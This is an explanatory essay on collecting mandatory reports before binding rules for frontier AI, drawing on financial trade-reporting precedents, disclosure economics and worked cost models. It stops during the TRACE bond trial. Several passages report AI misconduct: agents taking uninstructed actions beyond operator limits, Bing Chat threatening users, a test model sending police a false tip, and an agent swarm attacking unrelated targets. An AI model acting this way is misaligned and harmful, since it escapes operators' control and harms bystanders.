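# Reporting and archiving before rulemaking as a first stage of frontier AI oversight

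## What a reporting-first approach to AI oversight would be

Reporting-first oversight is a proposal that governments collect information about advanced AI before setting rules on how companies must build, secure or release it. Companies that build the most capable models would have to report what they are training, how the models perform in tests and what has gone wrong. The reports would go into an archive open to researchers, and the rules would follow once officials and researchers had learned from it. The question is whether early oversight should consist mainly of such reports or needs binding safety rules from the start.

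The proposal is meant to address a lack of information. No broad US law requires developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters). A few states, including California through its law SB 53, have begun to require some reports.

### What developers would report

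A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Lawmakers need a more precise test, and most have used the amount of computation that goes into training the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act has one at 10^25. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains that this measure is practical because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas test results are available only once the model exists, and effects on society appear only after release. But the number of operations is a rough proxy for danger, and outsiders cannot check it unless they can monitor the developer's computers.

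An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can find unknown flaws in software. Either the developer or an outsider may run it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists in detail what a report might contain. For a training run, it would cover the model's architecture, the computing power, how data is collected and filtered, and the objectives that steer the training. For evaluations, it would give the results of internal and external tests, with the underlying code and data. Developers would also describe their safeguards, including the occasions when those did not work.

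"Incident" is the least settled of the terms. Kolt and colleagues count concrete harms, such as deaths, serious injuries, cybersecurity breaches and damage to vital infrastructure or the environment, as well as near misses, which are harms that could have happened but did not. In October 2026, three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defined the term differently. Their voluntary guide for companies, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the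 company, but an attack in which a person tricks the model into misbehaving does not. Two archives that followed these two definitions would hold different events, and a researcher counting incidents could find a rise in one and a fall in the other.

An archive is a lasting, structured store of reports that people outside the reporting company can search and analyse. Some partial archives already exist. The AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Partnership on AI set up, held more than 2,000 reports by 2024, but Kolt and colleagues note that it covers only tangible harms from systems already in use. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers press coverage of AI incidents. Both depend heavily on information that is already public, a limitation that mandatory reports would remove.

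A duty to report differs from a substantive rule, which governs how a company builds, tests, secures or releases a model. If a model gives good advice on making a biological weapon, a pure reporting duty requires the developer to tell the authorities but lets it release the model anyway. A substantive rule could forbid the release. In its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, sent to the White House science office, the think tank GovAI called for both kinds of measure. It wanted more visibility for regulators, and it also wanted developers to assess risks, bring in outside experts, follow shared guidelines on release and meet cybersecurity standards. The two kinds overlap somewhat in practice. A company that has run no evaluations has no results to report, so a duty to report results in a fixed format will tend to become a duty to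 run the tests.

### Where the proposal came from

In the earliest version, governments would have measured AI themselves, and companies would have reported nothing. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed tracking scores on public benchmarks, counting research papers and testing products on the market. Their example was NIST, which in 2019 had evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. A footnote in their paper rules out any access to corporate information beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. Later proposals shared their motive, however. They predicted that without such measurement, AI products would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

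Public information about AI seemed less adequate after the release of ChatGPT. In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, the technology publisher O'Reilly (2023) argued that regulation should begin with mandatory, regular disclosure of the measures developers already use to manage their own systems. Regulators would later turn the best of those practices into requirements. His precedent was accounting. Merchants devised bookkeeping for their own use long before governments made companies publish their results in a standard form. He thought rules might have to come before industry practice in the case of a "one way door", such as the spread of small models that anyone can run on a laptop and nobody can recall.

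The accounting precedent has proved hard to follow. Congress required standard financial reports in 1933 and 1934 and left the details to the accountants, who took until 1973 to centralise the work in one standards board (O'Reilly, 2025, *One Year Later*). In a foreword to the same piece, the AI Disclosures Project, which O'Reilly co-directs, concedes that it "didn't get very far initially" because it struggled to find a standard language for AI.

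O'Reilly also joined Hadfield and Cuéllar in proposing a simpler start, in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). They observed that only the companies knew what they were building or which safety tests they ran, and that even they were guessing about their competitors. Developers of models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4 would therefore disclose size, training methods, data and known capabilities to a government office, in confidence. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, but any company that filed honestly could register its model. The registry need not impose any other substantive requirements for now. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* suggested a still milder scheme, a voluntary pilot in which leading laboratories would report computing needs and capability tests to a government office.

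McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) described the registry in detail in *AI Model Registries*. Developers would register a model before its release, confirm or correct the entry twice a year, and pay fines tied to their turnover if they did not comply. McKernon and colleagues distinguished the registry from mandatory standards, which govern how a company works, and from licences, which govern whether it may do the work. They argued that standards and licences suit industries that understand their hazards, and that AI's tests and safety standards were still immature. They proposed the registry as a foundation for those later rules.

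Researchers would get little out of the registry because only approved officials could read the entries. The public could only check whether a developer had registered a particular model. Kolt and colleagues had proposed a compromise a few months earlier. Details of training runs would go only to governments, while information about evaluations, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to any developer that contributed reports. That comes closer to a research archive, but it would leave out most academics because the experts would need very secure systems and expertise that governments lack.

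The idea entered legislation through the California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter safety bill. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues start from what an international scientific report on AI called an "evidence dilemma": early rules may turn out useless, but good evidence may arrive too late to help. They call incident reporting a "critical first step" towards weighing the costs and benefits of regulation. They also write that transparency alone is often insufficient, and recommend adding outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 followed within months of the report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and identifies similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

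A small group of people produced much of this work. Hadfield co-wrote the 2023 commentary and both of the 2024 papers. Cuéllar co-wrote the commentary and *Trust but Verify*, collaborated on the registry paper, and co-led the California report. The documents are therefore better evidence of one idea developing than of independent experts converging on it. None of them contains the whole reporting-first approach. Whittlestone and Clark's proposal includes no duty to report, the proposed registries are closed to researchers, and the California report treats reporting as one part of a package.

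Some people want the same reports to serve as an alarm. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles as a minimum, so that governments know when to restrain AI development. An alarm has to be fast and can tolerate some false positives, whereas research material has to be consistent from year to year, so the same reporting form may not suit both.

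### Four claims inside the proposal

The case for starting with reports depends on four claims: the reports are accurate, someone learns from them, they arrive in time, and better rules follow. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an archive could be perfectly accurate and still achieve nothing if nobody read it.

An accurate record must also be complete, and proponents themselves doubt that it would be. McKernon and colleagues warn that developers have incentives to stay off a registry, such as avoiding further regulation, and that without penalties its contents may be neither accurate nor useful. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance even with mandatory reporting in medicine, where reactions to vaccines often go unreported. Companies also can't report events they don't notice. More recently, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that several jurisdictions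 already require incident reports, yet the public learned of the latest incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the AI firms' own announcements and companies that AI agents had broken into. This suggests underreporting but doesn't show it, because the public wouldn't have seen reports filed confidentially.

Learning from reports takes skilled people with time to read them. Hoefer lists what a large body of reports could reveal, such as which failures of control recur, which safeguards catch them, and which behaviours look alarming in a test but rarely lead to harm. No single report can show these patterns, and paying people to compare many reports is expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports would cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years. Whittlestone and Clark warned of a different failure,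 a measurement office that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government" and produces information that does not quite fit the decisions officials have to make.

The time between an event and a response to it includes the delay before a company detects the event, the delay before it reports the event, and the delay before anyone acts on the report. Hoefer describes a model under test at Anthropic that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A strict reporting deadline that began at detection would have shortened only the last few days, not the two months before detection.

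The claim that reporting leads to better rules is the hardest to test. Lawmakers would have to act on the archive and write better rules than they would have written without it, a comparison nobody can observe directly. An archive might also be worthwhile if it showed that a proposed rule was unnecessary. But critics of disclosure warn of "transparency washing", in which companies and governments point to disclosures instead of making real changes.

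### The comparison with financial trade reporting

Finance offers a way to test these claims, because regulators have required reports of private deals for more than two decades and outsiders have studied the results. Two kinds of deal matter most.

A bond is a loan that its holder can sell. Investors usually trade bonds through dealers rather than on an exchange, so for a long time few people besides the parties knew the price of a trade. Since 2002, American dealers have had to report corporate bond trades to a system called TRACE. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, now runs TRACE and publishes many of the prices. Publication began with some bonds and reached others later, so economists could compare the two groups.

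A swap is a private contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on a rate, a price or an event. For example, one company might pay a fixed 4 per cent a year on $10 million and receive the market interest rate, which varies. In a credit default swap, one side pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a named borrower defaults. Unlike a bond trade, which is over within days, a swap can bind both parties for years, so a regulator looking for danger needs to see every contract still in force. Firms must report their swaps to a regulated database called a trade repository, or a swap data repository in US law.

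The crisis of 2008 made the lack of such records an emergency. That September the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and in the same week the insurer AIG, which had sold far more protection through credit default swaps than it could honour, needed a government rescue. Regulators had no full record of who owed what to whom, so they could not tell which firms would fall next. In 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries agreed that firms should report privately negotiated derivatives, the class of contracts that includes swaps, to trade repositories. The US Congress required this in the Dodd-Frank Act a year later. Bond reporting had begun earlier, to give investors fairer prices. After the market for mortgage securities seized up in the crisis, partly because nobody could agree what they were worth, FINRA extended TRACE to them too.

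AI closely resembles the swaps market before 2008 in two respects. First, only the parties to a swap knew its terms, much as only a developer knows what went into a training run, and both have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Second, the firms are complex enough that their own managers may misjudge the danger. AIG's managers did not grasp what their swaps could cost them, and Bommasani and colleagues doubt that AI developers can fully understand the risks of their models by themselves.

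The comparison with financial trade reporting is weak because that system relies on large numbers of similar reports. Firms report millions of trades, and each looks much like the next, with a price, a quantity, a date and two parties. An analyst can average them, spot outliers and lose a few without harm. Frontier models are few and unlike one another, and developers describe them partly in prose and partly through tests that have no common standard. A single missing report may concern the most important model. Finance also adopted substantive rules alongside reporting after 2008. In the same agreement, the G20 leaders promised to move standard swaps into central clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller, and to require more capital against the rest.

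Swap reports are also easier to check. Every swap has two parties, and in the EU both generally have to report it, so a supervisor can compare the two reports. A training run has no second party, and an evaluation inside a laboratory leaves only the developer's account. Incidents sometimes involve a second party, as when a model breaks into another company's systems and that company can give its own version. Reporting on AI will therefore probably be no more accurate than reporting in finance. If banks get dates and prices wrong even when a counterparty can contradict them, developers are unlikely to do better when they describe their own tests.

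## The arguments for reporting before rules and against waiting

One argument for reporting first is that officials know much less about frontier models than developers do, so the rules they write may require the wrong things. These mistakes can last, because companies build whole departments around compliance, and established firms may come to like rules that are harder for newcomers to meet. If reports come first, lawmakers can see which practices work before making any compulsory.

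Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also defend California's SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives government bodies the power to check it. This eases only half of the dilemma, because lawmakers avoid a premature rule but the public remains exposed until the evidence arrives and somebody acts on it. Singer and colleagues partly concede this, writing that risks that were hypothetical before the law passed were documented within a year, and that SB 53 should not be the final chapter.

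### Why companies do not disclose everything voluntarily

If customers penalised companies for staying silent about risk, companies would disclose it without a legal requirement. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how this could happen, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five developers sell models with accident risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its own figure, but customers know only the range. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average, which is 3. The developers at 1 and 2 look riskier than they are, so they publish. The silent ones now average 4, so the developer at 3 publishes too. That leaves an average of 4.5, so the developer at 4 publishes, and customers can work out that the last developer has a risk of 5.

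Unravelling happens only under demanding conditions. Customers must know that each developer has the information, the developer must be able to prove it at no cost, and both sides must interpret it the same way. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers hold back facts even when disclosing them would not damage the company's future earnings, because outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

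This assumption changes the example a lot. Suppose many developers are spread evenly over the five risk levels, and half of them have never run the test. The silent group then includes untested developers, whose risk averages 3, and tested ones that found a 4 or a 5. Customers estimate the group's average risk at about 3.4. A developer that measured a 3 still gains by publishing, but those that measured a 4 or a 5 stay silent and seem safer than they are.

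Dye's account fits AI better than unravelling does, because outsiders rarely know which tests a laboratory has run. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft search assistant that sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes. Longer reports do not remove the problem. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has said of his company's risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

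Unravelling also depends on the buyers being the people who bear the risk. A model could help criminals break into the computers of a hospital that was never the developer's customer. The developer's customers have little reason to pay less for the model because the developer says nothing about that danger.

### How a duty to report can discourage testing

These are good reasons for a legal duty to disclose, but the duty can leave less information to disclose. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to find out how harmful their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good results and withholds bad ones. A mandatory rule makes it publish whatever it finds, so testing becomes a riskier investment and fewer companies test.

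A hypothetical example shows how a duty to publish test results can discourage testing. A developer earns 10 if it can show that its model is safe, 2 if the public learns that the model is dangerous, and 7 if the public knows that nobody has tested it. The chance that the model is dangerous is 0.3. Under a duty to publish, a developer that tests earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 on average before paying for the test, only 0.6 more than if it doesn't test. Without the duty, a developer that publishes nothing earns perhaps 6, since customers suspect that it may be hiding something. A developer that tests and publishes only good results then earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 on average, which is 2.8 more than if it stays silent. If the test costs 2, the developer runs it only when it can withhold a bad result.

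Let π(h) be the company's profit when the public believes that the product's expected harm is h. Under mandatory disclosure, a test is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]) to the company, which is its average profit once the harm is known minus its profit without a test. Under voluntary disclosure, the test is worth more because the company can stay silent whenever disclosing the result would reduce its profit.

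Polinsky and Shavell find that, for any given stock of information, mandatory disclosure is better than voluntary disclosure because the public learns the bad news as well as the good. It does worse only if it discourages so much testing that the public loses more good news than it gains bad news. They add that this problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing, so the obvious remedy is to require tests along with reports.

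Product testing requirements tend to be narrow. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke. An official list of AI evaluations would probably leave similar gaps, and a developer that had to report everything it found would have a reason not to test for what the list left out. It is uncertain how strong that reason would be, since developers also test their models to find out what they can sell.

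Related models disagree about the best rule. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found mandatory disclosure desirable when the seller does the investigating, because sellers who are allowed to stay silent investigate too much. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, showed that this result depends on buyers and sellers being equally well informed at the start. If sellers already know more about what they are selling, as AI developers surely do, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome.

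Heavier penalties may not help either. In the model in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017), sellers disclose less often as damages rise or detection becomes more likely. One likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has kept quiet. A fine paid to the state would not have that effect, so the result is a weak argument against fining AI developers.

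Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that advises companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing attorney may later find the document and show it to a jury. They conclude that since firms left to themselves will avoid creating such records, the law should require them, and courts should be able to compare a developer's records with those of its peers.

### When an interim rule beats waiting

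A worked example with invented figures can show what the choice between adopting a rule now and waiting for evidence depends on. Suppose that a new class of models has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous, and that a dangerous class does 100 units of harm a year. A rule would stop all of the harm but impose 20 units a year in compliance costs and lost benefits. Lawmakers look five years ahead. Reporting adds no burden and eventually settles whether the class is dangerous, after which lawmakers keep or adopt the rule only if it is.

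A permanent rule adopted without any information costs 20 a year, or 100 over five years. With reporting alone, the expected harm is 0.3 × 100 = 30 for each year lawmakers wait for data. They then adopt the rule only in the dangerous case, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6 a year. The five-year total is 30 + 4 × 6 = 54 if the data take one year and 4 × 30 + 6 = 126 if they take four. An interim rule with reporting costs 20 for each year of waiting and an expected 6 a year afterwards, for a total of 44 if the data take one year and 86 if they take four.

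| Expected cost over five years | Danger 0.3, data after 1 year | Danger 0.3, data after 4 years | Danger 0.1, data after 1 year | Danger 0.1, data after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule and no reporting | 150 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Permanent rule, no reporting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reporting alone, then a rule if needed | 54 | 126 | 18 | 42 |
| Interim rule plus reporting | 44 | 86 | 28 | 82 |

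The interim rule is better when the probability of danger is 0.3, and reporting alone is better when it is 0.1. The two policies are identical once the data are in, so they differ only in the years of waiting. Each of those years brings an expected harm of *pH* without a rule, where *p* is the probability of danger and *H* is the yearly harm. With a rule, each year costs *c*, the price of the rule. The interim rule is therefore better whenever *pH* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 20 and *H* = 100, the break-even probability is 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2.

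The length of the delay does not appear in that condition and affects only the size of the loss from a wrong choice. At a probability of 0.3, going without the interim rule adds 10 to the loss if the data take one year and 40 if they take four. The delay does affect the decision when lawmakers can choose only between reporting alone and a permanent rule. Reporting alone then leads to a smaller loss if the data arrive within about 2.9 years. Financial regulators waited longer than that for usable data on swaps, so a four-year delay is plausible.

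The most questionable assumption is that a rule can stop the harm no matter when the rule takes effect. If the harm instead begins in the first year and nobody can halt it, as might happen if a company published a dangerous model and copies spread, the later rule achieves nothing. At a probability of 0.1, reporting alone then costs 50. The interim rule costs 28 if the data take one year, so the ranking reverses, and the break-even probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.05. If the data take four years, reporting alone still costs less, at 50 against 82, but only because the calculation ignores everything after the fifth year. Over twenty years, the interim rule costs less in that case too, at 112 against 200.

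Rules can also be irreversible. An interim rule saves money only if lawmakers drop it when the evidence shows the models to be safe. In the example, with a 0.3 probability of danger and data after one year, the interim rule loses its advantage once the chance that lawmakers fail to drop it exceeds about 18 per cent. With data after four years, it stays ahead even if it is certain to become permanent, because it costs 100 and waiting costs 126. The risk that a rule becomes permanent is therefore a good argument for waiting only if the evidence comes quickly. An expiry date in the law would weaken that argument further.

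The rule may also not work. If it stops only half of the harm, it prevents an expected 15 a year at a cost of 20, so waiting is better even at a probability of 0.3. The immaturity of AI safety testing counts against early rules mainly because a mandatory test that misses half of the dangerous models may not be worth its cost until somebody improves it.

An interim rule might also slow learning. A ban on release would prevent the incidents researchers hoped to study, and they could not tell from an archive without incidents whether the rule was working or had never been needed. If the ban delayed the answer from one year to four, the loss would be 86, compared with 54 for reporting alone. A ban would affect an archive less if it included laboratory evaluations, which do not depend on release.

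Finally, the example assumes that the class of models stays fixed for five years. Amodei considers even a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). At that pace, if it takes four years to answer a question from the archive, the answer may be about models that nobody uses any more.

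### How much evidence a rule should need

The disagreement over evidence is partly about how high *p* must be before lawmakers act. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani, the lead author of the later California report, and sixteen co-authors, argued that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". This makes sense for expensive rules that are hard to undo. But a standard based only on the strength of the evidence leaves out the size of the harm. If the harm is five times the cost of the rule, the break-even probability is 0.2. At fifty times the cost, it is 0.02, and lawmakers should act on evidence much too weak to be published in a scientific journal.

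Others set a higher bar. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep the existing rules until people understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Princeton's Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject estimating the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate it. They have a point about precision, but to apply the condition, lawmakers need to judge only whether the danger is above or below the break-even level, which will be clear enough in some cases.

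Casper and colleagues answer all of these writers by distinguishing substantive rules from process regulation, which governs how developers work. They compare substantive rules to a ban on a food ingredient and process regulation to a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to introduce process regulation at once, because it produces the missing evidence. They propose fifteen process measures, including model registration, records of computing use, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

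That position is close to reporting first, and it exposes a weakness in the 2024 article. Casper and colleagues note that Bommasani and his co-authors also favour a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, but do not say what regulators should do to bring them about. Waiting for evidence that nobody has a duty to produce corresponds to the row of the table with the worst outcome at a danger of 0.3. Casper and colleagues also go beyond reporting, as their list includes risk assessments by independent third parties.

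Critics of waiting raise another objection, which applies equally to reporting-first oversight. The available evidence covers some dangers better than others, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies publish what flatters them. There is almost no evidence of rare disasters before they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings.

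Several years without a disaster may be only weak evidence that a class of models is safe. In the worked example, a dangerous class might produce a visible disaster in only one year out of ten, with ten times the harm when it does. Four years without a disaster would then lower the probability of danger from 0.3 to about 0.22, which is still above the break-even level. An archive of incidents alone would therefore barely change lawmakers' estimate of the danger, which is a strong reason to collect near misses and test results too.

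Casper and colleagues also accuse industry of using calls for evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. They point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not list. The article now carries a note that several authors have other affiliations. These ties are a reason to examine the argument more closely, but they do not refute it.

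Objections to reporting itself come mostly from people who expect it to grow. In the R Street Institute's *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market think tank, warns that sweeping disclosure mandates can burden companies and still produce little useful information. He would limit reports to critical incidents that involve specific capabilities, and he fears that reports would lead to lawsuits. A narrow duty would burden companies less, and officials might be more likely to read the reports. But researchers would then see the worst events without the near misses and uneventful runs they need for comparison, so they could not tell whether a failure was common or rare.

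Casper and colleagues accept that process rules may lead to stricter ones later. They answer that this would happen only because the reports had persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of collecting evidence. Lawsuits are a harder problem, because Casper and colleagues want courts to use the records, while Thierer thinks the prospect of litigation might keep such a law from ever passing. Polinsky and Shavell's model gives his worry some support, because any extra penalty for bad news gives a company more reason to avoid finding it.

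### Proposals to test and block models

Two heads of leading AI companies have proposed going beyond reports. One of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for an American standards body, funded mostly by the industry and overseen by the federal government, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would update its evaluations perhaps every quarter and eventually write tests that developers could not see in advance. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

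Hassabis modelled his proposal on FINRA's role as a rule-maker but left out its archive of bond trades. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026), who had made a similar proposal in April, describes how such a self-regulatory organisation works. All firms in the industry must join. They fund the body and help to write its rules, which a government agency can change or veto. Congress has used this arrangement for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, where it expected ordinary agencies to be too slow or to lack expertise.

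The idea quickly won support, and Fortune (2026) listed Satya Nadella of Microsoft among its backers. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to be at work within months (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Hassabis's plan also moves from gathering information to making rules, but its rule becomes binding when the tests turn out to work, whereas under reporting-first oversight lawmakers act when the evidence shows that models are dangerous. In the worked example, this means waiting until the rule is effective rather than until *p* is certain, which answers the objection that early rules may stop too little of the harm. The voluntary phase still has the weakness that Dye described, since a laboratory with something to hide can stay away. But outsiders could at least see which laboratories had stayed away, and could infer more from their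 silence than they can now.

Critics of self-regulation commonly argue that the industry ends up running it for its own benefit. Thomas would guard against this by giving independent members a majority on the board, as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. He would also let the supervising agency write a rule itself if the self-regulatory body missed a deadline. He warns that established developers have an interest in deciding who counts as a frontier developer, because that determines who pays and who votes.

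Thomas also doubts that governments would refrain from intervening while they waited. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company disable it, and officials lifted the restriction only after informal negotiations. If governments improvise like this whenever they are alarmed, the downside of reporting alone is greater than in the worked example.

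In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasted Hassabis, who wanted a FINRA for AI, with Amodei, who wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day. In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the first of which is largely a reporting duty. As Stanton (2026) describes it in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and they would disclose serious incidents.

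The remaining principles are substantive rules. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, an internal use or even a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait a set period, which Parekh (2026) gives as 60 to 90 days in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, before using a new model much more capable than its predecessors to help build later ones.

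The last principle would slow the whole industry's advance. Amodei would do this by holding back models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safeguards, rather than by capping computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, considers the result close to a licence to train.

In the terms of the worked example, this plan is an interim rule plus reporting, and Amodei's reasons for it correspond to a high *pH* and to harm that is hard to reverse. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), pointed to AI's growing part in building its successors and described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right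 about the timing, even an archive that settled the question in one year would be too late. However, the plan's value depends heavily on his forecast, which is one executive's judgement.

Amodei also argues that one careless company could put the public at risk, however careful the others are. A law that only required reporting would not stop such a company. Embedded evaluators would also make reports more accurate, because a training run has no second party and they could partly fill that role.

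The evaluators might also offset a drawback in Amodei's position on liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting AI companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. Polinsky and Shavell found that disclosure duties can still discourage testing under such a negligence standard. The effect disappears only under strict liability, where a company pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Mandatory tests and resident evaluators would leave developers less free to avoid learning what tests would show.

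Amodei acknowledges in the September essay that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that suit itself. The plan is also unlikely to be adopted. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it was received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation.

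If lawmakers cannot pass an interim rule, they must choose between reporting alone and doing nothing. Reporting alone has the lower cost in every column of the table, but at a danger of 0.3 and a four-year delay it only reduces the cost from 150 to 126.

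## Corporate bond trade reporting: trials and staged rollouts

The American corporate bond market provides the best evidence that a duty to report can have an effect without further rules. From July 2002 dealers had to report every trade to TRACE, but at first the public could see the prices of only some bonds. In one trial, economists chose at random which prices to publish.

### How TRACE works

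Dealers that belong to FINRA, which was called the NASD until 2007, must report their trades, but investors do not. A dealer files one report for a trade with a customer, and when two dealers trade with each other, each files a report. The report identifies the bond, any other dealer involved, and the time, price and quantity of the trade. It also shows whether the dealer bought or sold, and whether it traded on its own account or as an agent for a customer.

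Dealers at first had 75 minutes to report a trade. The NASD cut the limit to 45 minutes in 2003, 30 in 2004 and 15 in 2005 (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*, 2019). If a bond's trades were subject to publication, the NASD released the price and size of each trade as soon as it received the report. It withheld the dealers' names and the exact size of large trades, disclosing only that a trade had exceeded $5 million, or $1 million for high-yield bonds, which have low credit ratings because their issuers are more likely to default.

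The NASD first published trades in the bonds that it thought publication was least likely to harm. It began in July 2002 with highly rated issues of at least $1 billion and 50 high-yield bonds that an older system already covered. It added smaller issues with strong ratings in March 2003, another 9,558 bonds in October 2004, and a last group of 3,016, mostly high-yield, in February 2005. By then, according to the NASD, the public could see 99 per cent of corporate bond trades in real time.

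Trading costs were falling across the whole market in these years, so a simple comparison of costs before and after publication would give publication too much credit. Economists instead subtract the change in a comparison group:

effect = (cost after − cost before, newly published bonds) − (cost after − cost before, comparison bonds)

They could do this because dealers were also reporting the trades the public could not see. The method assumes that costs in the two groups would have changed the same way without publication. That is questionable when the groups differ in size and credit rating, as the NASD's did. Choosing the bonds at random makes the assumption much safer.

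### The trial with 120 bonds

The NASD was cautious about publishing trades in bonds rated BBB, the lowest investment-grade rating, because some dealers and regulators feared that publication would make the bonds harder to trade. It therefore commissioned three economists, Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri, to run an experiment, which they describe in *Transparency and Liquidity* (2006). They formed 90 pairs of BBB bonds, matching bonds from the same industry with similar ages, times to maturity and levels of trading, and picked one bond from each pair at random. On 14 April 2003 the NASD began publishing trades in the chosen bonds while keeping trades in their partners private. It also published trades in 30 rarely traded bonds that had no individual partners.

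Goldstein and his co-authors measured trading costs using cases in which a dealer bought a bond from one customer and sold it to another within five days. The difference between the two prices, called the spread, is the dealer's gross profit and the customers' cost. Across all BBB bonds, the spread averaged $2.32 per $100 of face value on trades of up to $10,000, but $0.52 on trades of more than $1 million.

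On trades of between $51,000 and $100,000, the spread for the newly published bonds fell from $1.47 to $0.66 per $100, a drop of $0.81. The spread for their unpublished partners fell by $0.26, so the estimated effect of publication was a drop of $0.55. An investor who bought $100,000 of such a bond and later sold it would have saved about $550.

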